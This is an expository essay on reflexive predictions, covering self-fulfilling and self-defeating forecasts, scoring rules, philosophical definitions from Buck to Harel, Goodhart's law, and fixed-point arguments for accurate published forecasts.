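# Tests and Predictions That Change What They Measure

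## Tests, forecasts and what they are about

A reflexive prediction is one that changes its own chance of coming true by being made, published or acted on. The usual way to judge a forecast is to compare it with what happened. If the forecast helped to cause or prevent the event it predicted, that comparison no longer shows how well the forecaster understood the world.

*Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) quotes in full a standard example from the philosopher Roger Buck (1963). An agricultural economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a sharp drop in its price. So many growers believe the forecast and turn land over to other uses that the glut never comes, and the price may even rise a little. The economist may have read the market correctly, and the growers acted sensibly on the forecast, yet it turned out false. It was a self-defeating prediction, one that makes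 its own truth less likely.

The sociologist Robert Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. His fictional Last National Bank is flourishing in 1932, with a large part of its resources in liquid form. Then a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors queue to withdraw their money, the queue alarms others, and each withdrawal gives the remaining depositors more reason to hurry. No bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, so the Last National fails within two days. In Merton's account, the bank had been solvent and would have lasted for years without the rumour. A self-fulfilling prediction, one that makes itself more likely to come true, can therefore start out false and become true. Merton called the result a "reign of error", because the people who spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof that they were right all along.

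Real cases are harder to interpret. In September 1927 the US Department of Agriculture forecast that cotton prices would drop over the next few months, and they did. Townsend recounts in *This Was a High-Powered Instrument That Sent its Projectile to the Vitals* that Congress believed the forecast had caused the drop and forbade the department to publish cotton price forecasts. Isengildina-Massa and MacDonald (2009), in *U.S. Cotton Prices and the World Cotton Market*, date the ban to 1929 and its repeal to 2008. Congress may have been right, but the record would look the same if the department had correctly forecast a drop that was coming anyway.

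Software now makes such predictions constantly. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) points out that if a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video and so displays it prominently, the visitor becomes more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts a clear road, drivers switch to it and fill it.

### How people judge a test or a forecast

Merton remarked that predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. The ordinary measures of a good test or forecast suit targets like the comet. Explaining where those measures fail requires stating them first.

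The target is the quantity or event that someone wants to learn about. A proxy is something they measure in its place because it is easier to observe. A test is a procedure whose result people treat as evidence about the target. When a school gives a pupil forty reading questions and she answers 32 correctly, her ability to read is the target and her score is a proxy for it. A proxy can change without its target changing. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical family who learn that a model for predicting students' success gives weight to the number of books at home, and who then buy more books. If they buy a hundred, the proxy rises by a hundred, but the child has not yet learned anything. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical regularity tends to fail once people rely on it to control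 or reward behaviour. Goodhart's law overlaps with reflexive prediction, but the two are not the same.

Many tests give a yes or a no. Suppose 1,000 people take a blood test for a disease that 100 of them have, and the result is positive for 90 of the 100 who are ill and for 45 of the 900 who are well. The false positive rate is the share of people without the disease who test positive, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Readers often confuse this with the chance that a positive result is wrong, which is one in three here because 45 of the 135 positive results belong to people without the disease.

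Other forecasts are stated as probabilities. The World Meteorological Organization's forecast verification guide lists different methods for checking a yes-or-no forecast of fog and a stated probability of rain. One dry day does not refute a forecast of a 70% chance of rain. Over many days, however, an observer can check the forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. If the forecaster is well calibrated, rain falls on about 70 of every 100 days given a 70% chance.

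Calibration alone is a low bar. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning has perfect calibration and is no help to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella. Glenn Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote at the US Weather Bureau, where the trouble, as he saw it, was that meteorologists had argued for over half a century without agreeing on a scale of goodness for forecasts. The score that now carries his name is the average squared error of the probabilities:

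Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, f is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* uses two sample forecasts, 0.92 for an event that happened and 0.34 for one that did not. The squared errors are 0.0064 and 0.1156, and their average is 0.061. Lower is better. A perfect record scores 0, someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, and the forecaster with the daily 30% scores 0.21. (Some writers put a minus sign in front, so that higher is better.)

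A man who tells the town that the Last National has a 95% chance of failing this week scores 0.0025, which is close to perfect, although he was wrong about the bank's finances and his talk helped to ruin it. An economist announces an 80% chance that the wheat price will fall, but growers respond by abandoning wheat and the price holds. He scores 0.64, much worse than tossing a coin, even if he understood the market better than anyone. Both scores are calculated correctly, but they compare each forecast with an outcome that the forecast itself influenced.

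### Observing and intervening

Looking through a record to see what happened after a certain kind of forecast differs from issuing such a forecast and seeing what it does. Statisticians write P(Y | F) for the probability of outcome Y among the cases in which somebody issued forecast F. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) uses P(Y | do(F)) for the probability of Y after someone steps in and issues F, whatever the circumstances would otherwise have led them to say. The "do" comes from the theory of causal models and marks an action rather than an observation.

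Suppose a country has 100 banks, 20 weak and 80 sound. Analysts can tell which are which, and they publish warnings about the weak ones only. Half of the weak banks fail, as do 5% of the sound ones. Someone who compares only the failure rates of banks with and without warnings may conclude that the warnings caused failures, even though the banks with warnings were already weaker.

Suppose instead that somebody picks a bank at random and publishes a warning about it. If depositors ignore warnings, the chance that this bank fails is 20% × 50% + 80% × 5% = 14%, the same as with no warning. If depositors panic, so that a sound bank fails 30% of the time after a warning, the chance is 20% × 50% + 80% × 30% = 34%. So P(failure | do(warning)) is 14% in a country where depositors ignore warnings and 34% in one where they panic, while P(failure | warning) is 50% in both. No analyst in either country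 ever warned about a sound bank, so the two countries' records look identical and can't be used to tell them apart.

The same difficulty arises in social life. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) gives the example of a teacher who expects a student to excel, and the student then does well. The student's talent may have produced both the expectation and the good results, or the expectation may have led the teacher to teach better or more warmly, which improved the results. Teacher and student will usually assume that talent was the cause, which is reasonable because it often is. Biggs distinguishes the two explanations by asking what would happen if the teacher held a different belief about the same student. The results would change if the belief had caused them, but not if talent had. Researchers therefore pick students at random and convince the teacher that they have unusual promise,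 so that the teacher's belief cannot be a reflection of the students' talent.

### Three questions inside "what will happen?"

Ask an economist what will happen to the price of wheat and the question has at least three meanings. Put some figures on Buck's example. Say that the price has an 80% chance of falling if growers keep their land in wheat and a 20% chance if they switch, that without a forecast they would all keep it, and that on reading "80% chance of a fall" they switch with probability 75%. (Growers here move together, to keep the sums short.)

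One meaning is what would happen if no forecast were made, which here is 80%. A forecaster who tells nobody can safely aim for this figure. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that in 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot change events, from public ones, which may. The US cotton ban made the department's predictions private by law. Townsend was able to analyse forecasts that the department had kept making before each crop year since 1964 but had never published.

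Another meaning is what will happen if this forecast is issued. That is P(Y | do(F)), and with F set at 80% it comes to 25% × 80% + 75% × 20% = 35%. Boeken and colleagues call a forecast correct when it equals the distribution of outcomes that follows from issuing it, and by that definition the published 80% is wrong. The economist cannot fix this by publishing 35% instead, because growers will respond differently to 35% than to 80%, and the true figure will change again. In 1954, economists took up the problem of whether there is a number that would still be correct after it was published.

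The remaining meaning is what would happen under each possible response. Here the economist issues a conditional forecast, which gives a separate prediction for each action that people might take: 80% if growers stay with wheat, 20% if they switch. Both figures stay true whatever the growers decide. Boeken and colleagues note that the climate projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change have this form, since they give future temperatures for each of several scenarios of air pollution. An epidemic forecast would also have this form if it gave one figure for infections with social distancing and another without it.

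Conditioning on the response works only if the forecast affects the outcome through that response alone. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. A high predicted risk can lead to a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. The bank could account for this by predicting default separately at each interest rate. But applicants who know about the model may also change their payment habits to look safer, and separate predictions for each rate don't account for that.

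People who use forecasts often want the answer to one of these questions but check it against another. Some US school districts predict each student's chance of graduating so that they can help those whose chance is low, an example Kehrenberg and colleagues take from earlier work. Suppose the model gives a student a 40% chance, the school finds her a tutor and she graduates. The prediction looks poor compared with the outcome, but the school wanted to know how she would do without help, and 40% may have been an excellent answer to that. To decide which students should get tutors, the school needs the conditional forecast, which gives each student's chance with a tutor and without one. A student at 40% whom a tutor would lift to 80% has a better claim on the tutor's time than one at 30% who would stay at 30%.

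### A short history

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that an economic forecast issued with authority would set off activity that invalidated it, and concluded that such forecasting was impossible with the tools of economic theory and statistics alone. Merton introduced the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948 and mentioned its counterpart, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote. In 1954 Grunberg and Modigliani, writing on prices, and Herbert Simon, writing on elections, answered Morgenstern by showing that a public forecast can in principle still come true. The philosopher Karl Popper renamed the phenomenon the "Oedipus effect", a label that Biggs dates to 1957, after the oracle whose prophecy helped to bring about the events it foretold. Philosophers of science argued over definitions in the 1960s and 1970s and then, on Harel's account, largely dropped the subject for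 decades. Meanwhile, statisticians and machine-learning researchers kept assuming that no model could alter the process its data came from. Juan Perdomo and colleagues abandoned that assumption in a 2020 paper, which allowed a deployed model to change the data it would later receive, and a literature has since grown up around that paper. Machine-learning papers call such predictions, which philosophers had earlier called "reflexive", "performative". The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it describes utterances such as "I apologize" that perform an act rather than describe one.

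## Which predictions count as reflexive

Wheat forecasts and rumours about banks are easy cases. Philosophers who tried to define a reflexive prediction exactly found harder ones, such as a forecast that comes true because newspapers write about it regardless of what it predicts. Their definitions differ on whether anyone has to publish or believe the prediction, and on how to tell whether it affected the outcome.

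### Buck's four conditions

Roger Buck's definition of 1963, which Harel quotes, has four conditions:

- The prediction would have had the opposite truth value if its publication status had been different, for instance if the forecaster had kept a published forecast private.
- Its actual status was necessary for the people involved to hold the beliefs on which they acted.
- People believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have done so if someone had published it.
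- Something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least surprised the forecaster or someone discussing the case.

The wheat forecast meets all four conditions. It would have come true if the economist had kept it to himself, and he had not expected that the growers who believed it would switch crops.

The condition about abnormality excludes cases that few people would call self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a railway timetable. A timetable is a prediction of sorts, and a train listed for 8.05 leaves at 8.05 because the driver has read it. Buck's condition excludes this case because everybody expects drivers to read timetables. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum (1963), in *Comments on Professor Roger Buck's Paper "Reflexive Predictions"*, praised Buck for noticing this tacit contrast between normal and disturbed conditions. But what people find normal changes over time.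 Traffic engineers now know that a forecast of a clear road fills the road. If drivers and forecasters all came to expect this, the forecast would no longer meet Buck's definition, although it would still fill the road.

Harel argues that Buck should have asked whether people believe a forecast, not whether it is public. Growers may ignore a published forecast for years, then come to believe it and switch crops, even though its publication status hasn't changed. This objection is weaker than it looks, because the growers could never have come to believe the forecast if it had stayed private. Buck's conditions therefore still hold.

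Predictions that people use without publishing are harder for Buck's account to handle. A teacher may privately expect a pupil to do well and so set her harder exercises, or a computer may predict a customer's interest in a product and display an advertisement for it. Neither announces the prediction. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, cover both cases by requiring that a prediction be used, not that it be published. On their definition, a prediction is self-fulfilling if someone treats it as credible enough to use, the thing predicted is sensitive to that use, and the outcome comes about for that reason. The credibility need not rest on evidence. A police captain may rely on a computer's prediction because the department's procedure requires it, because other forces do the same, or because he has no other prediction to use.

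### Publication without belief

In 1973 the philosopher George Romanos proposed a simpler definition, under which a prediction is reflexive if the way people word and spread it is one of the causes of its coming out true or false. In 1976 Mary Vetterling simplified this further by dropping the wording and keeping only the spreading. Neither definition requires anything abnormal or any belief on the audience's part.

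Harel thinks this is too broad and offers two counterexamples. In one, a scientist's theory predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. Say it predicts 500, and there would be only 480 if he kept the forecast to himself. He publishes it in a journal, and twenty newspapers run a story about it because he is famous or the subject is fashionable. The editors have no opinion on whether his figure is right, and may not have understood it. Their stories bring the total to 500, so the forecast comes true.

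The other example needs no editors. A scholar who studies publication statistics predicts that 100 papers will appear next year in those journals of his field that take papers without editing or peer review. Without him there would have been 99. He publishes the prediction in one of these journals, and his own paper is the hundredth. (Had there been 100 anyway, he would have made it 101 and refuted himself.)

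Under Romanos and Vetterling's definition, both predictions are self-fulfilling, although nobody reacted to a belief about the number of reports or papers. Harel says this makes the definition unsuitable for his purpose, which is to study how people react to predictions, but he doesn't say the definition is wrong. There is a good reason to count such cases as self-fulfilling when judging forecasters. The scholar's forecast, like the rumour about Merton's bank, came true, but that is no sign that he understood his subject.

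Lowe (2021), in *Self-Fulfilling Science*, excludes both examples by requiring that people act in response to the content of a prediction or theory. Reacting to the author's fame or adding one more paper to a pile does not qualify. According to Harel, Lowe does not require people to believe the content, and belief does seem unnecessary. A depositor may hear that the Last National will fail, think it unlikely, and move her savings anyway because moving them costs her nothing. If enough depositors do the same, the bank fails, though none of them believed it would.

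### Changing the odds

Romanos had held that a prediction is self-fulfilling only if some accepted or likely theory implies that spreading it was enough, in the circumstances, to bring about the event. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, found two faults in this account. First, scientists' acceptance of such a theory affects whether anyone can know that a prediction is reflexive, but not whether it is reflexive. Second, an event can have more than one sufficient cause. If a bank was going to fail anyway, a warning of its failure did not make itself true, no matter how large a panic it set off.

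Kopec therefore calls a prediction strongly reflexive when spreading it is enough to reverse its truth value. (A prediction can spread without speech or print. Putting a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers, for example, passes on a prediction about her to anyone who knows what the group is for.) Even this definition leaves out cases that plainly belong. In Kopec's example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among people who have made up their minds, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favor him, a 1 in 1,024 chance. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Smith can now win only if all ten coins favor him, so the announcement has raised Jones's chance from under 0.1% to over 99.9%. The prediction is still not strongly reflexive, because the coins could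 have produced the same winner with or without the announcement.

His solution is to call a prediction weakly reflexive if spreading it changes the probability of the predicted event. Almost any forecast about people involves some chance, so this is the useful definition in practice. It also allows for degrees, from an announcement that barely changes the odds to one that nearly reverses them.

Kopec then calculates how strongly a successful prediction supports the theory behind it. Three voters, A, B and C, will each toss a coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst predicts that X will win because her hypothesis is that A will vote for X. If she keeps the prediction to herself, X wins with probability 3/4 when her hypothesis is true, since X then loses only if B and C both vote for Y, and with probability 1/4 when it is false. A win for X is three times as likely if her hypothesis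 is true, so it is fairly good evidence for it. If she instead announces the prediction and B responds by voting for X without tossing a coin, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2. A win for X is then only twice as likely if her hypothesis is true, so it is weaker evidence.

Other reactions to the announcement give different ratios. If X becomes certain to win when A votes for him but has a 1/4 chance otherwise, the ratio rises to 4 and the win is better evidence than before. If X has a 3/4 chance when A votes for him but is certain to win otherwise, the ratio is 3/4, and a correct prediction counts against the hypothesis that produced it. A strongly self-fulfilling prediction has a ratio of 1 because the event follows the announcement whether or not the theory is true, so the event doesn't support the theory.

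Kopec's definition excludes an event that would have been just as likely without the prediction. King and Mertens disagree about some of these cases. In their example, a teacher expects a pupil to succeed and sets her challenging exercises, which motivate her to succeed. Without the exercises, the pupil would have found some other motivation and done equally well. King and Mertens still call this a self-fulfilling prophecy because the teacher's use of the prediction produced the result, just as a careless bonfire causes a forest fire even if lightning would soon have started another. They exclude only the case where the pupil's work is so good that the teacher, though ready to mark it generously, never needs to. Their rule makes sense for deciding who is responsible for an outcome, but Kopec's is better for judging a forecast, since this teacher would have been right even if she had not influenced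 the pupil.

*The Significance of Self-Fulfilling Science* (Lowe 2018) presents a harder case for Kopec. In 1981, Gerald Marwell and Ruth Ames tested the hypothesis that people will contribute nothing to a shared good if they can leave the cost to others. Most groups gave 40% to 60% of what they had, but economics graduate students gave only about 20%. Some social scientists conclude that economics makes people more selfish by teaching them that everyone is selfish. Other studies suggest that selfish people are more likely to choose economics in the first place. Lowe sets that dispute aside and imagines a cleaner experiment, in which participants who hear the prediction "0%" give 20% and the others give 50%. The prediction has brought behaviour much closer to what it predicted, but the chance that everyone gives exactly nothing is still close to zero, so the effect is tiny by Kopec's measure.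 Lowe would instead measure how much closer the world comes to the theory's description of it.

Forecasts of a quantity are almost never exactly right, so it is natural to measure their distance from the outcome. But Kopec's account needs only a small change to handle them. If the prediction is restated as "those who hear this will give less than 30%", hearing it raises the probability that it is true from near zero to near one.

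### Two periods in place of a counterfactual

Kopec and Lowe both compare what happened with what would have happened if nobody had spread or used the prediction, and nobody can observe that alternative. Harel wants a definition that scientists can apply to the records they have. He treats reflexivity as a relation between a theory, its predictions of the same quantity in two periods, and a group of agents who react. A theory is self-defeating if its prediction was true in the earlier period and false in the later one, the agents believed the later prediction, their belief explains how they reacted, and their reaction was causally sufficient to make the prediction false. A theory is self-fulfilling if it meets the same conditions with "true" and "false" exchanged.

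Buck had ruled out comparisons over time because a single prediction of a single event cannot be true at one date and false at another. Harel avoids this problem by comparing different predictions from the same theory, since a theory can be right about rain on Sunday and wrong about rain on Monday. In his version of the wheat example, the economist's theory proves correct each time he tests it privately but fails once he publishes it, because growers who believe it plant less.

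The earlier period gives scientists a useful check. If the theory was already failing before anyone believed it, there is no need to blame the growers. But a good early record followed by a failure does not establish that the growers caused the failure. Suppose a blight also struck in the season when they cut back, and would have prevented the glut by itself. The growers believed the forecast, their belief explains why they planted less, and planting less was enough to falsify it. All of Harel's conditions hold, yet the forecast would have failed even if no grower had seen it. To exclude this case, we need to know what the blight would have done alone. Even without a blight, nobody can say that the growers' reaction was "causally sufficient" without some idea of what the price would otherwise have been. Harel has removed the counterfactual from his opening condition, but "explains" and "causally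 sufficient" still depend on one.

Some cases have no earlier period. A bank like the Last National fails only once, and some theories are public as soon as someone thinks of them.

Scholars still disagree about the history of the Black–Scholes formula, which is well documented and has two periods. An option is the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, called the strike price, on or before a set date. In 1973 Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what an option should cost, given the share's current price, the strike price, the time left, the interest rate and the share's volatility (how much its price fluctuates). For a one-year option to buy at $100 a share that now trades at $100 and pays no dividend, with interest at 5%, the formula gives $10.45 if volatility is 20% a year and $14.23 if it is 30%. Traders can also use the formula to calculate the volatility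 implied by an option's market price. If the formula is right, options on the same share with the same expiry date should all give the same volatility, whatever their strike price.

An options exchange opened in Chicago in the same year. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, in *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), describes how market prices at first were often far from the formula's but moved much closer over the following years. He attributes part of this change to the formula. Black sold sheets of calculated prices, and traders who carried them onto the floor bought options that looked cheap and sold those that looked expensive, which pushed prices towards the calculated ones. As Lowe explains, MacKenzie distinguishes between merely using a piece of economics, affecting the economy by using it, and making the economy more like the theory by using it. He calls the last "Barnesian" performativity,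 after the sociologist Barry Barnes.

The same record has another explanation. The formula assumes that people can trade without cost and borrow freely. Trading became cheaper and borrowing easier as the market grew, so prices might have approached the formula even if nobody had used it. Either explanation would produce a poor fit followed by a good one, so comparing the two periods cannot show which is right, and nobody can rerun the 1970s without the formula. After the stock market crash of October 1987 the fit broke down again, and options that pay out in a crash have since tended to cost more than the formula gives when the same volatility is used for all options. MacKenzie suggests that a selling strategy based on option theory made the crash worse. If so, using the theory helped to worsen the fit after first helping to improve it.

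Black–Scholes is also a borderline case of a prediction, since a pricing formula is at least partly a tool. *Performative Power in Science* applies the word "performative" to models, explanations and classifications as well as predictions. Lowe reports that the philosopher Uskali Mäki objects to the word. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, but writing down a formula in front of traders does not create the market it describes. Traders have to use the formula, and their trades then move prices. On this view the formula's influence is ordinary cause and effect.

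### Missiles, asteroids and snow leopards

Merton claimed that self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions occur only in human affairs and are "not found among predictions about the world of nature". In 1956 Grünbaum answered with the counterexample of a homing missile. A computer predicts that the missile will miss its target on its present course and sends it new instructions, so the missile turns and hits. Grünbaum asked how this differs in principle from an economist's forecast that leads growers to change their plans. Buck replied in 1963 that the missile follows instructions, whereas growers act on beliefs. Grünbaum answered that he had been criticising Merton's definition, not Buck's, and Buck concluded that they were engaged in "a polite exercise of talking past each other".

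Harel agrees, but separates two claims that they had treated as one. He rejects the claim that such predictions occur only in the social sciences, and gives two examples. In the imaginary one, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will hit the Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it, and the news drives an engineer to invent one that does. The real one is the snow leopard, which several zoologists writing between 1979 and 1991 thought might soon die out. Conservation programmes followed, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature took it off the list of endangered species. Harel credits the programmes, which is plausible, but the dates alone don't prove it, because a species can also leave a category when researchers count it better.

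Harel answers the other claim, that such predictions always involve people, by saying that they always involve agents, meaning things that act on beliefs to reach goals. He thinks humans are the only agents known so far, but he sees no reason why animals, robots, rational aliens or advanced AI systems could not be agents too. He notes that philosophers disagree about whether AI systems already are.

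For judging forecasts, the missile case belongs with the wheat case, whether or not the missile has beliefs. The computer predicted a miss and the missile hit, but the prediction may have been correct for the old course. King and Mertens's definition handles such cases more easily than Harel's because it emphasizes use. It also covers a video service that displays whatever it predicts a visitor will like, even though the visitor may click without knowing about the prediction.

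### Changes in the proxy and changes in the target

A prediction can come true because the world changed or because someone measured the world differently. King and Mertens illustrate this with a teacher who expects a student to succeed. If she sets harder work and the student learns more, the target has changed. If she only marks the exam more generously, the proxy has changed and the student knows no more than before. Generous marking is harder when the prediction is that a student will answer at least 40 of 50 multiple-choice questions correctly, because the answer key leaves the teacher little discretion.

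Predictive policing can change both recorded crime and actual crime. Many American cities have used software to predict when and where crime will be high. When a captain sends extra patrols to a predicted hotspot, the officers record offences that they would otherwise have missed, so recorded crime rises even if residents' behaviour doesn't change. If the patrols also deter some offenders, fewer crimes take place. The forecast "crime will be high here tonight" can then be self-fulfilling for police records and self-defeating for actual crime.

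The best-known warnings about proxies come from the 1970s. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He had in mind the relation between interest rates and the amount of money people held, which had looked steady enough for the authorities to steer by and then broke down. The popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's wording from 1997. (Her "target" is a goal that someone sets, not the quantity that a test is about.)

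In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". These are separate harms. Campbell described police forces that improved their crime figures by leaving offences out or recording them as less serious, which changes only the indicator. When teachers drop everything that is not on the test, the children's education changes too.

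Robert Lucas's critique, also from 1976, is about the target. Economists were using statistical relations from past data to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas pointed out that those relations depend on how people make decisions, which changes when policy changes. He concluded that "any change in policy will systematically alter the structure of econometric models". In past data, for example, unemployment may be low when inflation is high because inflation has taken workers and firms by surprise. If a government raises inflation on purpose to create jobs, workers and firms will soon expect it, and the jobs won't appear. Nobody in this example has manipulated a measurement, and people may be responding to the policy without having seen any forecast.

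*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which a proxy fails when people select or act on it.

| Mechanism | How the proxy fails | Example | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Picking the highest scores also picks good luck | A school gives scholarships to its top scorers, some of whom guessed well | Neither proxy nor target |
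| Extremal | A relation that holds in the usual range fails far outside it | Children who read faster usually understand more, but one who gets through 1,500 words a minute is skimming | Neither, if people only select |
| Causal | Someone raises the proxy, but the proxy does not cause the target | The family who buy a hundred books to improve a prediction about their child | The proxy |
| Adversarial | People with aims of their own exploit the proxy | Police record burglaries as lesser offences | The proxy, and sometimes the target |

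In the regressional case, a proxy can fail because of arithmetic alone, without any reflexive prediction. Suppose ability and luck each account for half of the variation in test scores, and both follow a bell curve. Pupils who score 20 points above the average will then be only about 10 points above it in ability. An archivist who picked the best scripts from a box of fifty-year-old exam papers would run into the same problem, although none of the candidates could react to her choice.

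Kehrenberg and colleagues deny that performative prediction merely repackages Goodhart's law, and they cite traffic forecasts as evidence. Drivers who crowd onto the recommended road are trying to get home, not to game the forecast, which fails because they trust it. They take Goodhart's law to be about deliberate manipulation, but Goodhart wrote more broadly about regularities that someone uses for control. Their conclusion still holds on his wording, because a navigation service can send everyone down the same road without trying to control them. The two ideas overlap where people change their behaviour to get a better prediction, as when loan applicants rearrange their finances to suit a bank's model.

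A forecast can also lose its value because people act on it successfully. In *Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (1997), Ben Bernanke and Michael Woodford considered a proposal that central banks base policy on private forecasts, tightening whenever forecasters expect inflation above its target. If that worked perfectly, every accurate forecaster would always predict that inflation would hit the target. The bank could then learn nothing from the forecasts about the pressures it has to offset.

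Some invented figures show how the forecast loses information. Suppose the bank wants 2% inflation, and forecasters learn of a rise in oil prices that would push inflation to 3% if the bank did nothing. For every point by which the forecast exceeds 2%, the bank takes one point off inflation. The accurate forecast is then 2.5%, because the bank responds to the half-point excess by taking half a point off 3%. If the bank responds nine times as strongly, the accurate forecast is 2.1%. At ninety-nine times, it is 2.01%. A forecaster who publishes to one decimal place will print that as 2.0%, so the bank does nothing and inflation goes to 3%. The more strongly the bank responds, the closer the accurate forecast is to 2%, until rounding or a trivial error hides the difference. In this case the forecast changes inflation itself, through the bank's response, and that change is the purpose of the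 policy.

### Being measured, forecast and classified

Social scientists use "reactivity" for several effects that differ in what people react to. *Reactivity in the human sciences* (Marchionni, Zahle and Godman 2024) distinguishes reactions during data collection from reactions to the results. An interviewee who gives the answer she thinks the researcher wants is reacting to being studied, whether or not anyone has made a prediction about her.

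Researchers define this kind of reactivity in two main ways. Some say it occurs when people's awareness of being studied changes how they behave, and others say it occurs when a study affects people in ways the researcher did not intend. The definitions usually agree, but they can differ when a researcher deliberately acts enthusiastic about a task so that participants try harder. If participants notice her enthusiasm and try harder, this is reactivity under the first definition but not the second, because she intended the effect. Reactivity does not always spoil a study. Marchionni and colleagues describe an argument by María Jiménez-Buedo and Francesco Guala about participants who pick up hints that they should follow a social norm and then follow it. If they would meet the same norm in ordinary life, the experiment may still be a good guide to how they behave there.

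When a prediction is published, people react to what is predicted. The wheat growers would have behaved differently if the economist had forecast a shortage, whereas the interviewee might have tried to please the interviewer whatever the study was about. Harel also sorts these reactions to predictions by whether anyone could have foreseen the reaction and whether people were trying to prove the forecaster wrong.

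The philosopher Ian Hacking described a third effect in 1995, in which people react to the category that experts put them in. Unlike electrons, people classified as alcoholics or as long-term unemployed know that the label carries a judgement, and they may embrace or resist it. Either way they change, so what experts knew about the category goes out of date. The experts revise their account, people react to the new version, and the process repeats. Hacking called these looping effects. They can occur without a forecast, but they can also make one wrong, even if nobody has seen it. Someone who predicts in a sealed letter how many people will have a certain diagnosis in ten years may be wrong because the diagnosis has come to cover different people by then.

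## When a published forecast can be accurate

If the wheat economist replaces his published 80% with 35%, the new figure changes the chance again. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) showed in *The Predictability of Social Events* that a forecaster can sometimes avoid this repeated revision by choosing a figure that will be true once it is public. Herbert Simon reached the same result for elections that year. Critics have argued since about how often the conditions for this result hold.

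### The proof

Suppose a radio station forecasts what share of a town's households will drive to the lake on Sunday. Let f be the forecast and g(f) the share that goes after the station broadcasts f. The forecast is accurate if g(f) = f, and mathematicians call such an f a fixed point of g. At least one fixed point exists if g is continuous, because f and g(f) both lie in the same closed interval, from 0 to 1.

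Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain the proof with a pencil and a square. Forecasts run from 0 to 1 along the bottom of the square, and outcomes run from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from bottom left to top right. The town's response to a forecast of 0 is a point on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and its response to a forecast of 1 is a point on the right edge, on or below it. Any line that joins the two points without lifting the pencil or leaving the square must touch the diagonal, and the forecast at that spot is accurate. For several quantities at once, such as the price and the size of a harvest, the result follows from a theorem that L. E. J. Brouwer proved in 1912.

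Continuity means that a small enough change in the forecast makes only a small change in the outcome, so a graph of outcomes against forecasts has no jumps. Forecasts and outcomes must also lie in the same bounded interval. If prices had no ceiling and every forecast pushed the price to a dollar more than the forecast, no forecast would be accurate. The interval must also include its end points. Suppose attendance always came out halfway between the forecast and 100%. Only a forecast of 100% would be accurate, so a forecaster who was not allowed to say 100% could never be right. Harel separately lists one more assumption, that each forecast has a definite response.

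### Three kinds of response

Suppose 80% of households go to the lake when the station predicts that it will be empty, and each ten-point increase in the forecast reduces attendance by five points. The share of households that go when the station publishes a forecast f is then g(f) = 0.8 − 0.5f. If the station publishes 80%, only 40% go. The forecast is accurate when f = 0.8 − 0.5f, which gives 1.5f = 0.8 and f = 0.533, or 53.3% of households.

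The station could also approach this figure by trial and error, publishing each week what happened the week before: 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on. Roger Buck took the theorem to be about such corrections and thought it required them to converge. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, answered that he had misunderstood it. A more contrary town, with g(f) = 1 − f, shows the difference. There the corrections run 80%, 20%, 80%, 20% for ever, yet a station that published 50% would be right the first time. (Convergence does matter to engineers who keep retraining a model on data that it has changed.)

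Simon was interested in the bandwagon effect, in which voters join the side that a poll puts ahead, and the underdog effect, in which they rally to the side that it puts behind. Suppose 55% of voters intend to vote for a candidate, and a published forecast gains her two percentage points for every ten it puts her above 50%. A published forecast of 56.3% would then be accurate. If the forecast loses her two points instead, the accurate figure is 54.2%. A pollster who knew the size of the effect could allow for it in either case.

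If the response to a forecast changes abruptly at some threshold, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose a government releases its reserve of drinking water whenever the forecast chance of a shortage is 50% or more, and that a shortage is certain without the release and impossible with it. The actual chance of a shortage is then 100% for any forecast below 50% and 0% for any forecast of 50% or more, so no published forecast can be accurate. The forecaster could still say truthfully what would happen with and without the release.

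A less decisive minister would make an accurate forecast possible. Suppose the chance that he releases the water rises steadily from 0%, when the forecast chance of a shortage is 45%, to 100%, when the forecast is 55%. A published forecast of 50% is then accurate. But it is hard to find, because a forecast of 49% makes the chance of a shortage 60%, and a forecast of 51% makes it 40%.

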